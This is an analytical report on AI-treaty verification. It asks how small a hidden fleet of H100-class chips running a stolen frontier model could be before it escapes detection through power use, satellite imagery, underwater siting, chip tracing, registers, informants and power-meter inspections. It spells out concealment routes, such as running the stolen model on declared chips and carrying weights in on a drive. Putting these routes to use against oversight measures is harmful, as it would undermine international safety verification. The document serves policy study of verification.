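If a state leaves chips off the register, other governments can look for the electricity the chips use, the building that houses them, the sales that supplied them and the people who know about them. All of these traces get fainter as the fleet gets smaller. If the state instead runs the stolen model on chips it has declared, there is no secret building or missing chip to find.

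### Electricity

Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. On that basis, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Cooling and other overheads typically add another 20% to 40% at peak, according to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's guide to how it finds and measures AI data centres.

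The table scales the 130 MW down to the smaller fleets, without the overheads. It converts power into homes using Scher and Thiergart's comparison of about 6 MW with about 5,500 American homes. The data centre counts come from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), except for the range at 1 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten derived from the same paper.

| Fleet of H100s | Power draw | American homes with the same draw | Data centres of similar size or larger, worldwide, 2023 |
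|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 kW | about 20 | no count |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | about 1,200 | roughly 1,300 to 30,000 (above 1 MW) |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | about 12,000 | 335 to 1,325 (above 10 MW) |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | about 120,000 | 110 to 225 (above 100 MW) |

The counts are probably too low, because they miss many Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for themselves, and the industry has grown since 2023. A fleet of 100,000 H100s would still need one of the world's few hundred largest data centres, but 1,000 would fit in any of several thousand.

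Comparing a site with other kinds of buildings is less helpful to an inspector. Chips that run day and night draw a steady load, which distinguishes them from an office but not from many other electricity customers. Koopmanschap and Barten list hospitals, hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges among the customers that look similar at 1 MW. At 10 MW, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines look similar. American officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, which is about what 58,000 H100s draw. An inspector could not pick out the load of sixteen H100s among those of millions of small businesses.

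A foreign government also needs the local utility's cooperation to read its records, and the state hiding the fleet can tell its utilities to refuse. That state may not need the grid if it has naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Any of these could power 10,000 H100s, and the larger ones could power 100,000.

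The same amount of computing power also needs less electricity as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite growth in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year, or about four times in three years. On chips three years newer than the H100, 10,000 H100e would draw about 3 MW instead of 13. Unlike a detection limit in megawatts, one in H100e therefore goes out of date as soon as the state buys newer chips.

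### What satellites can pick out

Most of the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outside the building. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

These features become less unusual as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten worked through the cooling equipment at each size:

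- A site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, although the building itself may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building is odd.
- At 1,000 H100e, suppliers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers with no towers. About 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, which is 30,000 for every million buildings.
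- At 100 H100e, everything fits in a 12-metre container, cooled by the same kind of unit that 43% of commercial buildings have.

They conclude that detection works down to about 10,000 H100e and gets much harder below that. MIRI's judgement is similar. In the notes to a version of its draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI calls 100,000 chips easy to find and 1,000 "unclear". The next table compares the two judgements.

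| Fleet | MIRI | Koopmanschap and Barten, nothing hidden | Koopmanschap and Barten, deliberately hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Easy to find | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 H100e | Probably fairly easy | Mostly detectable | Could stay hidden |
| 1,000 H100e | Unclear | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 H100e | Quite difficult below this size | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

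The last column applies to a state that has broken a treaty to run a stolen model, and it is the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they have not investigated concealment enough and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect.

### How much of this anyone has measured

The table mostly contains expert judgement. MIRI cites no test to support its ratings, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

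At 1.3 kW per chip, those four sites could have powered between about 400 and 2,500 H100s, a range that includes most of the estimates for a standing cyber campaign and for military planning. The program missed all four, which is a poor result, but four sites are too few to prove much. A program that found half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. One of the four was a university cluster, which presumably had no reason to hide. The test therefore measured how well the program recognises ordinary data centres, and nobody has published a comparable test on hidden ones.

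Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centres gives a different kind of evidence, because its researchers had to find the sites as well as recognise them. In November 2026 they estimated that the catalogue covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten had reported 15% from an earlier version. The 45% is not a detection rate either, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the missing 55% may therefore be at sites it never looked for.

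Epoch AI usually finds a site through a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database, then uses satellite images and planning permits to confirm its location and estimate its size. For example, its researchers found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, after the *New York Times* reported they were there. A secret fleet would have no announcement and probably no public permit. Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 MW even when companies aren't hiding them, and 100 MW is enough power for more than 70,000 H100s.

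Cooling equipment isn't a reliable sign even at large sites. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips run hotter, but for now they weaken the claim that 10,000 H100e would stand out.

A state could also hide 10,000 H100e in a known data centre that everyone thinks is for tax records or telephone billing. More than 80% of data-centre electricity went to non-AI work when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they doubt that satellite images can show which kind of chips are inside. Satellites would narrow the search to a list of candidates, and someone would have to go inside to check.

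### Data centres under the sea

A sealed data centre on the seabed has no visible cooling equipment. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine whether a state could hide 100,000 H100e this way in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They estimate that the fleet would draw 150 to 200 MW and need 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

A working site would be hard to notice. In most coastal waters, it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation in temperature, and radar and optical satellites can't detect anything that deep. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but that range is mostly within the state's own territorial sea. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations make a similar sound, so the hum would not be enough to identify a data centre.

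Building the site would be much more conspicuous. The world has only about 60 ships that can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the kind of power cable the site would need. About 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skill in making pressure hulls as building the site would. Satellites can track the ships and monitor the shipyards. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

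One technical objection to putting the chips underwater is that they would be hard to maintain, but this matters less for running a stolen model than for training one. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. One fault can stop thousands of chips during training, but if the chips are running separate copies of a finished model, it stops only one copy. Microsoft's underwater test capsule off Orkney lost fewer than 1% of its servers in two years without repairs, although it held no GPUs.

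That makes underwater inference more practical than underwater training, but a state would still have little reason to try it. A fleet of 1,000 H100e is already hard to find on land. A fleet of 10,000 would need 8 to 10 capsules of 2 MW each, as large as any working underwater data centre that Teague and colleagues found, and the state would have to hide the capsules from satellites during construction.

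### Chips that nobody has traced

Chips may be easier to track than buildings. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and most buyers are large and well known. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. (The figures seem to be in H100e, the unit Epoch AI uses for the world total.) Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

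Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of this remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million H100e would be enough for ten fleets of 100,000 or a thousand of 1,000. It is also based on what outsiders know, and Nvidia's sales records and the customs data of several governments would presumably lower it.

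Some of the missing chips are probably in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into the country by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The estimate combines two approaches. One starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted. The other multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each seems to sell.

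The first approach depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed, which nobody knows. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly because roughly the same share of tax evasion is detected. Dividing 300,000 by a quarter would give 1.2 million, but some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived. After allowing for this, the first approach gives about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

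The individual cases are more informative about a fleet of 1,000 to 10,000 H100e. Of the twelve alleged diversion cases that Epoch AI lists, seven involved between 1,600 and 10,000 H100e. One dealer told reporters of a single order for 2,000 chips. Deals of this size have apparently happened several times, so a state could have got the fleet it needed from one or two of them.

These deals were discovered, but often only after the chips had moved. Epoch AI notes that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, since catching a repeat offender reveals the earlier shipments. That helps a prosecutor more than an inspector, who needs to know where the chips are now. Tracing purchases also reveals nothing about a state that already owns enough chips legally or makes its own.

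### Registers, informants and inspectors

A treaty would add a register of chips, which Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up in less than a year. They argue for tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres because they expect a state that already had the chips could hide a cluster of 5,000. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a declared site.

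Tracking new chips could work well at any fleet size, because inspectors follow each chip and don't need to notice a building. If it did, a state could build a hidden fleet only from chips that existed when the treaty began, which are harder to account for. The register would have to be accurate to 0.05% to show that 10,000 H100e were missing from a world stock of 20 million, and to 0.005% to show that 1,000 were missing. A state could also explain a small gap by saying that the chips had burned out and been scrapped. Inspectors could demand to see the broken chips, but only those that failed after the register began.

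The notes on If Anyone Builds It list other ways to find small clusters. Authorities can check sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send in the police when they suspect smuggling. These powers would work against a company, but here the state is hiding the chips, and it controls the police and the records. If Anyone Builds It concedes that international oversight of such searches may not be enough if a country sets out to undermine the searches.

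Informants can reveal a fleet without the state's cooperation, and the chance that one does depends on how many people know about the fleet rather than how many chips it has. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a foreign government. With 50 people, the chance that at least one talks is about 5% a year, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and intelligence agencies do keep secrets among thousands of staff. But the calculation suggests that how the model is used matters as much as the size of the fleet. A cyber unit might limit knowledge of a 1,000 H100e fleet to a few dozen engineers and operators. A planning fleet of similar size would serve a whole headquarters, although most of its users might not know where the model came from.

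Once inspectors have a site to visit, they can determine whether it holds an undeclared fleet by counting the chips, checking their serial numbers and installing cameras. If a treaty let them visit every data centre above 10 MW, 26 teams each inspecting one site a week could cover Pilz and Heim's upper estimate of 1,325 sites in a year. Inspecting every site above 1 MW in the same time would take nearly 600 teams, based on the pair's upper estimate of 30,000.

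A programme of visits like this would make it much harder to hide a fleet of 10,000 H100e, which needs a building with an unusual amount of power. It would be much less effective against a fleet of 1,000, which doesn't have to be in a data centre. Inspectors would probably have the best chance of finding the smaller fleet through an informant or a suspicious purchase. Chips that report their own location would help, but Scher and Thiergart estimated that these would take two to four years to develop, and a state could try to tamper with the ones it already has.

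### Running the stolen model on declared chips

A large state could avoid most of this by declaring all its data centres, telling inspectors that they run permitted models, and using some of the capacity for the stolen one. How conspicuous this would be depends partly on how many chips the state has.

China is the only likely thief for which there are detailed public estimates of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts its total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 came from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. The other million or so is in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. A second estimate for the same publication, based on the needs of Chinese AI companies, was nearly the same.

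A state would be unwise to load a stolen American model onto chips in another country, so the 1.8 million H100e inside China are the better basis for comparison. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese official's figure of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which is reasonably close to the 1.8 million estimate.

| Fleet | Share of the chips inside China | Share of all chips China can use |
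|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 0.0009% | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 H100e | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 H100e | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 H100e | 5.5% | 3.6% |

Nobody would notice the loss of 1,000 H100e from a stock this large, and 10,000 is roughly the capacity of the Huawei chips that DeepSeek's founder reportedly said his company had. Taking 100,000 would deprive some companies of a large part of their capacity, and their engineers and customers might wonder why.

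The table may overstate the burden for work that depends more on memory than on arithmetic. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which provide only 224,000 H100e of computing power but have as much memory as 1.8 million H100s. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. About 8,300 H20s have the memory of 10,000 H100s. That is 0.6% of the H20s in China but only 0.07% of the country's total computing power.

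Smaller states have less room to do this. A country with 20,000 H100e would have to divert half of them to a fleet of 10,000, and it would have few enough sites for inspectors to watch each one closely.

### What power readings reveal about declared chips

Inspectors at a declared site could meter the power supply to check whether the chips are doing more work than their owner says. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work such a reading could not rule out. They measured the energy use of Nvidia's A100, which is older than the H100, and expressed the hidden work as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the number format its owner has declared.

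In the worst case the fraction is 1.16, so the meter can't rule out more hidden work than the chip's entire declared capacity. A value above one is possible because hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. In this case the declared work uses 42% of the chip's time and leaves 58% for the hidden work:

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

That is the most work the chip could do in the time left over, so in this case an inspector could calculate the same limit from the chip's data sheet without the power reading.

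The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, and a real operator might not be able to reach it. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of tests, one honest and one with hidden work, that drew the same total energy. The most they hid this way was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case for the A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The upper bound falls as the inspector learns more. Each row of the table adds a condition to the ones above it.

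| What the inspector has besides the power reading | Hidden work that remains possible, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared number format, confirmed | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it under known conditions | 0.34 |
| An assurance that any hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads in the study | 0.071 |
| An assurance that the chip was already warmed up and in use | 0.059 |

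Even the second row requires inspectors to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, which they can't do without knowing how fast the chip's clock was running. No method of checking the clock speed from outside is ready for use. Without such a check, the bound stays at about 1 even if inspectors rerun the work. The third row is an assumption about what a cheater would do, which inspectors can't confirm by measurement.

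If the results carried over to a whole site, a declared cluster of 10,000 H100e could hide work equal to 4,100 H100e at the demonstrated fraction of 0.41, or 590 H100e at 0.059. Even the lower figure, from the strictest case, would be enough for a standing cyber campaign. This conversion is rough because Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips of one model, read the energy from the chip's own counter instead of an outside meter, and offer no formula for a whole site.

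Measuring use in operations also suits training better than running a model. DeepSeek's fleet used only about 10% of its chips' 8-bit speed, equal to 20% of their 16-bit speed, because the chips spent so much time reading memory. A chip that did nothing but serve a stolen model would therefore use about 0.2 of its declared capacity, half of what the researchers managed to hide. But reading memory also takes energy, which would make the work easier to notice than the arithmetic in most of their tests. Finding out which effect is larger would require repeating the measurements on chips that are generating long answers.

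Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspector can trust the meter and that the declared work took place, so any hidden work is additional. A state that runs the stolen model instead of the permitted one violates the second assumption. The chips do about as much work as the owner declared and draw about as much power, so there is no excess to find. The researchers say that a power meter alone can't confirm that the declared work ran, and that their results concern the amount of computing, not the kind. A more detailed record of power use over time might distinguish training from inference, but running either model would be inference.

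Inspectors would therefore have to rerun samples of the declared work, with the limits described earlier, or control what enters the building. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep a model's weights inside a few closely watched data centres, because monitoring every use of a model is so difficult. That approach is meant to prevent theft and does not help once a thief has a copy.

A related measure might still help at the site where the thief runs the model. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connection between a group of chips and the outside world to the bandwidth that ordinary text requires. At 10 megabits a second, which is enough for the answers from a sixteen-chip site, loading GPT-5.5's weights would take about 22 days if Li's estimate of its size is right and the weights are at 4-bit precision. Three weeks of steady incoming data would be easy to notice. The state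 could avoid this by bringing the weights in on a drive, so the limit would work only if inspectors also controlled what people carried into the site.
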